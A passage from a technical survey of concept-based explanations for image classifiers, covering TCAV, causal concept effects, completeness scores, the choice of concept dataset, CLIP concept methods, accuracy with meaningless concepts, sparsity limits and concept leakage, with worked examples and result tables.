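| Kind of link | What it holds for the Black-billed Cuckoo | Clear bill | Bill in shade |
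|---|---|---|---|
| Binary assignment | black bill, white underparts | 1.7 (next: crow, 1.0) | 1.25 (next: other cuckoo, 0.9) |
| Single rule | black bill, no yellow bill, white underparts | holds | fails |
| Tree | cuckoo or crow, then black or yellow bill | 95% × 96% = 91% | 95% × 80% = 76% |
| Graph | weights for both bill colours and white underparts, no link to black wings | 2.4 (next: crow, 1.2) | 1.5 (next: crow, 0.75) |

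The rule is the easiest to state, but it fails as soon as one score crosses the cut-off. The other three still identify the right bird, but by a smaller margin. The binary assignment is the easiest to compare between species. The tree shows that the decision about the bill has become less certain. The graph model is the most flexible, but a person still has to interpret its weights.

### Does a readable link help if the feature is unclear?

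Suppose that the "black bill" score actually responds to the general look of a Black-billed Cuckoo. Simplifying the link between concepts and classes does not correct that score, so the explanations from all four models would still include the black bill, and they would all be false.

Binary assignments and fixed rules can make faulty concepts easier to find. With a binary assignment, a person can look up every class that shares a feature and check whether those classes have a visible trait in common. A feature assigned to both gulls and sparrows would stand out. A fixed link can also reveal faulty concept scores, because it cannot adapt to them and hide the problem as learned weights would. The correct rule revealed such scores on the artificial images of Schmalwasser and colleagues.

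An unnamed feature can also be useful. Someone who knows only that the feature separating Dobermans from Rottweilers is located on the head can predict that the model would confuse a headless Doberman with a Rottweiler. To judge whether the association is true of the animals, they would also need to know what the feature measures about the head.

Splitting features will not always help. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that a feature may represent a single thing in the network and still seem meaningless to people because they have no word for it. They doubt that a person could name a single concept that matters equally to 100 classes, which is the average number of ImageNet classes that use each of QPM's 50 features.

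## Measuring concept–class relations in classifiers without a concept layer

Most image classifiers have no concept layer, so they have no scores or weights labelled by concept. To find out whether such a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher has to supply the concept, work out how the network represents it, and measure how that representation relates to the zebra class.

### TCAV

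Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known way to do this, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). It starts in the same way as a post-hoc CBM, with a linear classifier that separates the activations of images that show the concept, such as striped objects, from those of random images. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector $v$. A post-hoc CBM would now train a new classifier on such directions. TCAV leaves the network as it is and checks, for every image of a class, whether the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly along $v$. Write $a(x)$ for the activations of image $x$, $h_k$ for the part of the network that turns activations into the score of class $k$ before the softmax, and $X_k$ for the images of that class.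 Then

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

$S(x)$ measures how sensitive the class score is to the concept for one image $x$, and TCAV is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations. The direction for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6), and the direction for "dotted" is (0.6, −0.8).

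| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to "striped" | Sensitivity to "dotted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| 4 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| TCAV | | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A score near 1 means that the concept raises the class score for most images, and a score near 0 means that it does so for few. The 0.5 for "dotted" doesn't mean that the concept has no effect, since moving along its direction would change the zebra score considerably in every photograph. TCAV counts only signs, so it can give a 1 to a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image. Like a single weight, a TCAV score means little without comparison to the scores for other classes, since a direction that raised all the class scores equally would get a 1 for each class.

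Even a meaningless set of images yields a direction. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues refit the direction many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images each time. A t-test checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the concept has no consistent relation to the class. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image network, this test removed some misleadingly high scores for the concept "dotted" in the zebra class. Among the directions that passed at that layer, "striped" was always the most important. With so many runs, though, even an average of 0.52 might pass, so the test doesn't measure how strong a relation is.

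Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they partly knew. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how much a network relied on the picture itself. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, both this accuracy and the picture's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable. When 50 people used saliency maps for some of these networks to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

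### Different scores from the same network

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that counting signs makes the score unstable for concepts with little influence. If the sensitivity is close to zero, a small change in the fitted direction can turn a "yes" into a "no". More example images make the direction more stable but may not help the score. In experiments in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the variance of TCAV scores first fell as the number of random images grew, then often levelled off. Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a "yes".

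TCAV scores also depend on the choice of layer. According to *GCAV* (2025), the scores for zebras in GoogLeNet vary widely between layers, and at one layer all the tested concepts score high. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that a direction fitted to "striped" may also represent "red" if the two often occur together, and may represent stripes on the right of the image if the examples show them there. In a skin cancer classifier, overlapping concepts made the TCAV results impossible to interpret, and the choice of images without the concept substantially changed what a direction represented. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking how similar the directions of related concepts are.

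### Sensitivity and cause

Even a stable TCAV score only describes how the class score responds to a direction inside the network. Adding the concept to the picture might have a different effect. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$ on the classifier's output $f(I)$ for an image $I$ as

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big].$$

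The notation $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to an image and leaving everything else the same. This differs from comparing images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't. If bicycles usually appear next to cars, images with cars will get higher bicycle scores on average, even from a classifier that ignores cars. Editing out the cars would leave those scores unchanged.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training a network to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar never changed its prediction, so the causal effect of colour was 0, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. This is probably because a boundary between red and green examples also separates mostly horizontal bars from mostly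 vertical ones, so the "colour" direction partly represents orientation.

They repeated the test with other colour combinations:

| Red among horizontal, vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference without intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98%, 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A TCAV score is a share of images, so it is not on the same scale as the other values. Even so, the score in the first row suggests a clear relation where there is no effect, and the scores for effects of 0.39 and 0.58 are nearly the same.

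Few real photographs can be edited this cleanly, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. For the last row of the table, one version of this method estimated the effect at 0.59, close to the true value, and another estimated it at 0.30. The generator learns from the same biased data as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. This is hard to detect when the true effect is unknown. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other.

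### How much a set of concepts explains

Ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of the network's accuracy a set of concepts can recover. They replace the activations at one layer with concept scores, which depend on how closely each part of the input matches each concept's direction. A small trained network $g$ converts these scores back into activations, and the rest of the original network computes the class. The completeness of the set is

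$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy from the concept scores} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the original network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}},$$

where "best" means over all choices of $g$. Unlike the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, which compares concepts with the information in the image, this one takes a particular network as its standard.

Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts and can depend on every one of them. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. If the set leaves out one of these concepts, the others predict the answer no better than chance, so completeness is 0. Adding the missing concept raises it to 1.

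It would be unfair to give that last concept all the credit. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory, and call the result ConceptSHAP. For a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, the share of concept $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

This is the average increase in completeness from adding concept $i$, over all the orders in which the concepts could be added. Suppose that "stripes" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "mane" alone 0.3, and both together 0.8. Adding "stripes" increases completeness by 0.6 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.55. The same calculation gives "mane" a share of 0.25, and the two shares add up to 0.8. Restricting the calculation to images of one class gives the shares for that class.

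Yeh and colleagues applied this to a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four automatically discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. By definition, their shares should add up to 0.97, but the published shares (0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141) add up to only 0.90.

A concept's share also differs from its effect on the classifier's score. When the researchers added phrases typical of the first concept, such as "wasting my time", to reviews, the average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases from the second concept lowered it only to 0.364, although that concept had the larger share. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews, which the first misses.

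High completeness doesn't make concepts meaningful. If every single activation in a layer counted as a concept, the set would contain everything the rest of the network needs, even if nobody could name any of them. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a general version of this:

$$\text{completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \cdot \text{reconstruction error}.$$

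The reconstruction error measures how far activations rebuilt from the concepts are from the original ones. The fidelity error measures how much using the rebuilt activations changes the network's output. $L$ limits how much the rest of the network can magnify a difference in activations. The completeness error is the smallest output error that any function of the concept representations could achieve, so it cannot exceed the fidelity error. Concepts are therefore nearly complete if the activations can be rebuilt from them accurately, regardless of what the concepts mean.

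Kůr and colleagues compare outputs with those of the original network, while Yeh and colleagues compare predicted classes with the true labels. When the network misclassifies an input, concepts that led to the right answer would raise Yeh and colleagues' score, even though they would describe the network less accurately.

### The choice of concept dataset

All these methods except automatic discovery need someone to choose examples of the concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much that choice matters. They took one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and explained it with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. One of their methods fits a sparse linear model that predicts the network's output from the human concept labels. These were the concepts with the largest weights for three of the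 scenes:

| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Both columns are for the same network. They differ partly because 12% of the Pascal images contain a dog, compared with 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

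TCAV's concept directions also differed between the two datasets. Across 32 concepts, the ADE20k and Pascal directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, close to the average of about 0 expected for unrelated directions. Yet both sets of directions detected their concepts well in their own dataset, with an average area under the ROC curve of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Good detection therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction is the right one for testing the network.

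Ramaswamy and colleagues also propose a way to compare concept datasets before using them to explain a classifier. They retrained the network's final layer to imitate the original predictions, using images from only one dataset at a time. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits for explanations built from the labelled concepts, which contain less information than the network's own features. They advise choosing a concept dataset that resembles the training data, but few datasets have concept labels.

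### Explaining CLIP's own predictions

CLIP can classify images without any training on the task by choosing the class name whose text vector best matches the image. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, explain such predictions using the phrases shared by two sets: phrases for the important parts of the image and phrases close to the predicted class name. For a bluetick coonhound, a breed of dog, the shared phrases described the snout.

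Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, instead rewrite the match as a sum over concepts. Their method, EZPC, learns a matrix $A$ with one column per concept. It multiplies the image vector $v$ and the text vector $t_k$ of each class name by this matrix:

$$c = vA, \qquad c_k = t_kA, \qquad \text{score}_k = \sum_j c_j\, c_{k,j}.$$

Each product $c_j\,c_{k,j}$ is one concept's contribution, and $c_{k,j}$ acts as a weight. Because $c_{k,j}$ depends only on the class name, the method can also explain classes that were absent from its training data.

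The columns start as CLIP's text vectors for the concept names. Training has two aims, to keep the columns close to those vectors and to keep the class probabilities close to CLIP's. Without the second aim, accuracy was close to zero, and when that aim dominated, unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations. Even in the balanced version, the learned columns were on average more similar to each other (cosine similarity 0.75) than to the text vectors they were named after (0.65), so the names only loosely describe what the columns measure.

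To explain a whole class, Ozdemir and colleagues average the concept values over nine random images. The top concepts for the Cardinal, a red bird, include "a red crest on the head", but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. For the American Goldfinch, which is mostly yellow, the top concepts include a yellow throat and breast, as well as a red crest and "chili peppers".

A further test measures where in the image the response to a concept occurs. It covers one species, the Indigo Bunting, and two concepts hand-picked from a list of about 5,000. The strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell inside the bird's outline in 96.7% of the pictures, compared with 1.7% for "a red face", which the bird doesn't have. However, only about half of the total response to "a blue-gray body" was inside the outline. As in the outline test of DINO-QPM, a response anywhere on the bird counts, even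 if it isn't on the body.

Ozdemir and colleagues removed concept contributions from EZPC's sum and measured how often the prediction changed. Removing the ten largest contributions changed 16.9% of the predictions, while removing ten random ones changed 1.4%. They present this as evidence that CLIP uses these concepts, but the largest terms in a sum are bound to matter more than random ones, and CLIP never computes this sum. EZPC chose the same class as CLIP for 93% of images with 100 ImageNet classes and for 72% with all 1,000. When the two disagree, EZPC explains a prediction that CLIP did not make.

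### Comparison with the weights of a concept bottleneck

In a bottleneck model with a linear label predictor, the sensitivity of a class score to concept $j$ is the weight $W_{yj}$ for every input. Applying TCAV to the concept layer would therefore add no information, because TCAV would be 1 for every positive weight and 0 for every negative one. In the middle of an ordinary network, the sensitivity can change from image to image, so a single weight could not describe it.

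TCAV can also test concepts that nobody considered when building the model, whereas the weights of a bottleneck cover only the concepts on its list. Kim and colleagues found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the network had no labels for gender. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, they found that a type of aneurysm scored high for the mild grade, although it indicates a more severe one. This was consistent with the model's errors, since the model often graded mild cases as moderate.

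Another advantage of causal effects is that they cover the whole path from image to class. If a "black bill" score responds to something other than the bill's colour, recolouring the bill in a photograph would hardly change the prediction, which would reveal the mismatch. This test also works on bottleneck models if someone can make the edit.

The contributions and the bias of a linear bottleneck add up to the exact class score, whereas TCAV scores don't. Kůr and colleagues prove that the contributions of discovered concepts can also add up to a class score if the path from the concepts to that score is linear. But this score is computed from the rebuilt activations, which may differ from the network's own activations.

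Reading a weight also requires no choice of layer or example images, whereas TCAV depends on both. Post-hoc CBMs only partly avoid this problem, since their concept directions still depend on the example images.

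## Why classifiers built on meaningless concepts can be accurate

A concept model can classify images accurately even if its concepts have nothing to do with the images. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to recognise 100 classes from ImageNet. As concepts, they used either words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law or 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs". The models still got more than 85% of the images right. The explanation for one photograph lists "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

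These models work much like Label-Free CBM, but their concept layer learns to reproduce scores from the vision-language model SAIL instead of from CLIP. Both the concept layer and the label predictor are linear. For comparison, a linear classifier trained directly on the image network's features reached 91.3% accuracy.

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already found that random words can work well for classifying bird photographs. They used CLIP to score CUB images against phrases of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, a linear classifier did as well on these scores as on scores for attributes written by GPT-3. With 256 phrases it lost little accuracy, but with 64 it did far worse. Phrases that differed only in colour, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", did better than random phrases when there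 were few of them but worse when there were many. The researchers suspected that CLIP's vectors for random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions, so enough of them preserve all the information in the image vector. Phrases about wings have similar vectors, so adding more of them provides little extra information.

### Two linear layers in a row

Write $a$ for the list of $d$ activations that the fixed network computes from an image. The concept layer is a matrix $P$ with one row per concept, and the label predictor has weights $W$ and biases $b$. Then

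$$c = Pa, \qquad s = Wc + b = (WP)\,a + b.$$

Because the product $WP$ is a single matrix, the class totals $s$ are a linear function of the activations $a$, just as they are in an ordinary linear classifier without concepts, where $s = Ga + b$. If training finds a $W$ for which $WP = G$, the concept model will make exactly the same predictions as the ordinary classifier.

Such a $W$ always exists if $P$ has at least $d$ rows that point in enough different directions, which random rows almost certainly do. In that case the activations can be recovered from the concept scores with a matrix $P^\dagger$, called the pseudoinverse, for which $P^\dagger P a = a$. Setting

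$$W = GP^\dagger \quad\text{gives}\quad WP = GP^\dagger P = G.$$

This calculation doesn't use the concepts' names. Standardising the scores doesn't change that, because it only rescales and shifts them, and $W$ and $b$ can compensate for both.

In an invented example, a network has two activations, and an ordinary classifier computes $2a_1 + a_2$, predicting "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Two nonsense concepts, "yeoxs" and "qkfns", have the randomly chosen directions (1, 2) and (−1, 1).

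| Photograph | Activations | Ordinary score | "yeoxs" | "qkfns" | "yeoxs" minus "qkfns" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | 7 | 5 | −2 | 7 |
| Cat | (2, −2) | 2 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Dog | (−2, 3) | −1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

With a weight of +1 for "yeoxs" and −1 for "qkfns", the concept model reproduces the ordinary score for every possible image. Any other two directions that don't lie on the same line would also work, with different weights. The usual kind of explanation for the first cat would list "yeoxs" with a contribution of +5 and "NOT qkfns" with +2. These numbers are correct, but the explanation is worthless because the concepts are meaningless.

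Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that two linear layers make the concept layer redundant is true only if there are enough concepts. With "yeoxs" alone, the two layers are still equivalent to one, but the model cannot copy the ordinary classifier. The dog's score of 4 lies between the cats' scores of 5 and −2, so no cut-off separates the dog from the cats. The number and variety of the concepts therefore determine how much the concept layer restricts the model.

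### Fewer concepts than activations

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how quickly this restriction disappears as random concepts are added. They consider a single class score, $w \cdot a + b$, and the best approximation to it that a linear layer can build from $k$ random concepts. If $E(k)$ is the expected squared difference between the two, then

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{if } k < d,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } k \ge d, \end{cases}$$

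where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction.

The proof uses the fact that the label predictor can reproduce whatever part of $w$ lies in the space spanned by the $k$ random directions. Because that space has a random orientation, this part accounts for a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$ on average. Each unit of the remaining squared length adds at most $\lambda_{\max}$ to the error. With 512 random concepts and 1,024 activations, the bound on the error is therefore half what it would be with no concepts.

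Half the error in a score need not mean many wrong predictions, because the predicted class changes only if the errors reverse the order of the top classes. The bound is also pessimistic when the activations vary mainly in a few directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that in such cases the original predictions can be recovered exactly from far fewer than $d$ concepts. Their construction makes three assumptions:

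- The activations lie in a flat subspace with only $m$ dimensions, so $a = Uz$, where $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1.
- The original classifier is linear up to the softmax.
- The concept scores are $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ contains at least $m$ random rows and $\sigma$ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh or no change at all.

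Undoing $\sigma$ gives $\sigma^{-1}(c) = PUz$. The matrix $PU$ has at least as many rows as columns, and because $P$ is random, its columns are almost certainly independent. Its pseudoinverse therefore recovers $z$, multiplying by $U$ recovers the activations, and the original classifier does the rest:

$$h(c) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(G\,U\,(PU)^\dagger\,\sigma^{-1}(c)\big).$$

Suppose the network in the cat example has a third activation that always equals the sum of the first two. Only two of the three activations are then independent, so two random concepts are still enough.

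Real activations probably don't lie in a perfectly flat subspace. Many researchers believe that they lie close to a curved surface of low dimension, and a theorem about random projections covers that case. To preserve all distances on the surface to within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-p$, the number of random concepts has to be of the order of

$$\frac{m \,\log\!\big(d\,V R\,\tau^{-1}\epsilon^{-1}\big)\,\log(p^{-1})}{\epsilon^2}.$$

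Here $V$ is the volume of the surface, $R$ measures how regular it is, and $\tau^{-1}$ is larger for more sharply curved surfaces. The number of concepts needed grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$, so a wide layer needs few extra concepts. On a curved surface, however, the label predictor may have to be non-linear to use the preserved information. Schmalwasser and colleagues also stress that the low-dimensional surface is a hypothesis, which may fail for some data.

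Their experiments fit this account. They drew random directions, froze them as the concept layer and trained only a sparse linear label predictor. As they added directions, accuracy on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the artificial Elements images approached that of the network without a concept layer. A separate decoder also reconstructed the activations from the scores more accurately as directions were added. Concept models trained in the usual ways, with concepts from Broden, ConceptNet or a language model, did only slightly better than the same number of random directions.

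### A non-linear concept encoder

Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two layers of the concept encoder to make accuracy depend on the concept list. The encoder still learns to reproduce SAIL's scores. On ImageNet100, the linear version was about equally accurate with relevant and nonsense concepts, while the ReLU version lost roughly 25 points of accuracy with nonsense concepts. Its accuracy with those concepts also varied more over ten training runs.

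The ReLU has a cost when the concepts are relevant. To reduce it, the researchers used distillation, in which the label predictor learns to match the outputs of the ordinary linear classifier as well as the correct classes. These are the accuracies on ImageNet100 with relevant concepts:

| Concept encoder | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Non-linear | 82.3% | 85.6% |

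The linear model came within a percentage point of the ordinary classifier's 91.3% accuracy after it was trained to imitate that classifier, which would be expected if it can represent nearly the same function. On the 365 scene classes of Places365, the non-linear model reached only 35.4% even with distillation, compared with 47.3% for the ordinary classifier.

A drop of 25 points is a useful warning, but the non-linear model still gets about 60% accuracy with nonsense concepts, on a task where guessing would get 1%. This is probably because the ReLU is inside the encoder. The encoder's last layer and the label predictor are still two linear layers in a row, so they collapse into a single linear function of the hidden features before them, and training does not require the label predictor to use the concept scores according to their names. However, those hidden features now have to be learned,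 and learning to predict an image's similarity to "magistrate" apparently preserves less information about its class.

Tapli and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. The top concepts of their distilled models look highly relevant, but they have not yet checked the models for leakage, meaning label information encoded outside the declared concepts, and they say future work must do so. The check is more important for distilled models because distillation trains the label predictor to match a classifier that never used any concepts.

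### Scoring a concept list before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to detect unsuitable concepts without training a classifier. A vision-language model scores an image against every concept on the list. After standardising the scores, they keep the 100 highest, turn them into proportions $p_j$ with a softmax and compute the entropy:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{c_j}}{\sum_l e^{c_l}}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

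The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 score the same. The researchers average it over the images. The relevant concepts come from GPT-3, except on CUB, where the researchers use the human-annotated attributes.

| Vision-language model, images | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL, ImageNet100 | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
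| SAIL, CUB | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| SAIL, Places365 | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| CLIP, ImageNet100 | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| CLIP, CUB | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| CLIP, Places365 | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

An entropy of 3.660 corresponds to an even split among about 39 concepts, and 4.504 to an even split among about 90. With SAIL, the score clearly separates relevant from irrelevant lists. With CLIP, which most concept models use, relevant concepts and Roman law score almost the same on ImageNet100, and Roman law has the lower entropy on the other two datasets. Across the four vision-language models that the researchers tried, Roman law had the lower entropy in 4 of 12 comparisons. The researchers warn that no single threshold works for all models, but the table suggests that for some models the score cannot even rank the lists correctly.

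The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* also tests whether the score can be used to clean up a list of CUB's attributes mixed with random words, which make up 25% of the list. The procedure repeatedly removes the concept whose removal lowers the entropy most. Random words made up 17.9% of the concepts removed, compared with 13.7% when concepts were removed at random. It is unclear how to interpret these figures, since about 25% of the concepts removed at random should be random words.

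Even where the entropy works, it measures only how selectively the vision-language model responds to a list, so a low value doesn't rule out errors in the concept labels.

### Limiting the concepts per class

Random concepts help because a label predictor can combine many of them, so another remedy is to allow it only a few. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class. For $C$ classes and $k$ concepts,

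$$\mathrm{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf 1\{W_{ij} \neq 0\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. To reach a target average of, say, five concepts per class, they use the elastic-net method of Wong and colleagues, choose the layer whose average is closest to the target, and set its smallest weights to zero until the average is exact. Since this is an average, some classes use more than five concepts.

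They compared several models, each with an NEC of 5, on CLIP features. The random baseline drew on a pool of between 512 and 4,096 untrained concepts.

| Accuracy with NEC = 5 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| Label-Free CBM | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

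Averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts per class, accuracy with random concepts rose to 39.6% on ImageNet and 77.5% on CIFAR-10. VLG-CBM's accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10. Differences in accuracy are therefore easier to see under a strict limit.

The limit also makes short explanations more complete. On CUB, deleting all but the five largest weights for each class changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM, which was already trained with an NEC of 5. For models trained without a limit, it changed 49% of predictions for Label-Free CBM and 81% for LaBo.

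However, random concepts can sometimes be fairly accurate even with a small NEC. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network trained to recognise the CUB species, random concepts reached 68.9% on CUB with an NEC of 5, well above Label-Free CBM (53.5%) and not far below VLG-CBM (75.8%). On ImageNet, random concepts also did much better with a network trained on ImageNet (41.5%) than with CLIP's features (18.0%). A network trained on the task has probably already moved the classes so far apart that even a random direction separates many of them, so five directions chosen from hundreds can be enough to classify many images correctly.

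The limit also does not correct the concepts themselves. When the researchers restricted LaBo to five concepts per class, its explanation for one yellow bird included the phrase "yellow head is thought to be a sign of maturity and wisdom", which no photograph can show.

Another difficulty is that tasks with more classes need more concepts. *Concept Flow Models* addresses this with its tree of small bottlenecks, and reports that the tree gains less accuracy from random dictionary words than a single flat bottleneck does. But a network that already separates the groups of classes well could help random concepts at each branching point, for the same reason it does in a flat model.

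### What accuracy cannot settle

High accuracy is therefore no evidence either way about whether concept scores mean what their names suggest. Two linear layers collapse into one for any list of concepts, including good ones. If a row of $P$ does measure how black the bill is, its contribution to the class total correctly measures how much the bill's blackness added, even though random rows could have produced the same total.

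On the Elements images, for example, random directions gave nearly the same class accuracy as the concept layer that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on true labels, even though that layer's directions almost matched the reference directions (cosine similarity 0.96).

The pseudoinverse shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a model with well-grounded concepts uses them to reconstruct the activations. Leakage measures address the separate question of whether such a model uses extra information in its concept scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues found signs of leakage even with the correct concept layer, so good scores don't guarantee that the label predictor uses only their intended meaning.

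The linear argument also doesn't carry over directly to the original CBMs, whose encoders contain many non-linear layers trained on human labels. Hard scores are a more obvious obstacle, because rounding to yes or no discards the fine differences that a label predictor could use to rebuild the activations. But as Saralajew and colleagues point out, yes-or-no answers that follow CUB's species-wide labels still identify the bird's species.

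A classifier can even be more accurate when trained on scores that describe the images less correctly. In their 2023 experiments with random phrases, Yan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CUB's 312 attributes. Accuracy was 47.4% with the yes-or-no marks that people had made for each photograph and 52.6% with CLIP's scores for the same attributes, although CLIP's scores often conflict with people's judgements about which attributes a bird has. The human marks are noisy and CLIP's scores are continuous, which gives CLIP an advantage unrelated to recognising the attributes.

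Saralajew and colleagues argue that researchers should find out where high accuracy on CUB comes from before crediting it to the concepts. One check that takes little compute is to retrain the model with irrelevant concepts, which Tapli and colleagues want to make standard. The comparison is fair only if both versions have the same number of concepts, sparsity and underlying network. On CUB, VLG-CBM's advantage over random concepts was 35 points with the CLIP network and 7 points with the network trained on birds.

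A large advantage over random directions means that the concept scores contain more usable information about the class. The scores may still measure something other than the named concepts, since a score that correlates strongly with the species would also outperform a random one.

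## Information in concept scores beyond the named concept

Even a concept score that is right for every picture can contain information that its name doesn't cover. In this invented example, an encoder gives all pictures of a species the same "black bill" score:

| Species | Share of pictures | Black bill | White underparts | "Black bill" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-billed Cuckoo | 25% | yes | yes | 0.9 |
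| American Crow | 25% | yes | no | 0.6 |
| Yellow-billed Cuckoo | 50% | no | yes | 0.1 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, every answer about the bill is correct. The Black-billed Cuckoo's 0.9 and the crow's 0.6 both mean "yes", but a linear label predictor can use the difference between them to distinguish the two species. Suppose it calculates a total for each species: 20 times the score minus 11 for the Black-billed Cuckoo, 10 times the score minus 3.5 for the crow, and always 0 for the Yellow-billed Cuckoo. It then identifies all three species from this one score. The explanation for the crow would list a contribution of +6 from "black bill", although a black bill cannot distinguish a crow from a Black-billed Cuckoo. If a birdwatcher confirms that the crow's bill is black by setting the score to 1, the totals become 9 for the Black-billed Cuckoo and 6.5 for the crow, so the predictor misidentifies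 the crow as a Black-billed Cuckoo.

This extra information is leakage, and it has two forms. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ for its score and $Y$ for the class. Task leakage means that the score contains more information about the class than the true value does:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Inter-concept leakage means that it contains more information about another concept $j$:

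$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

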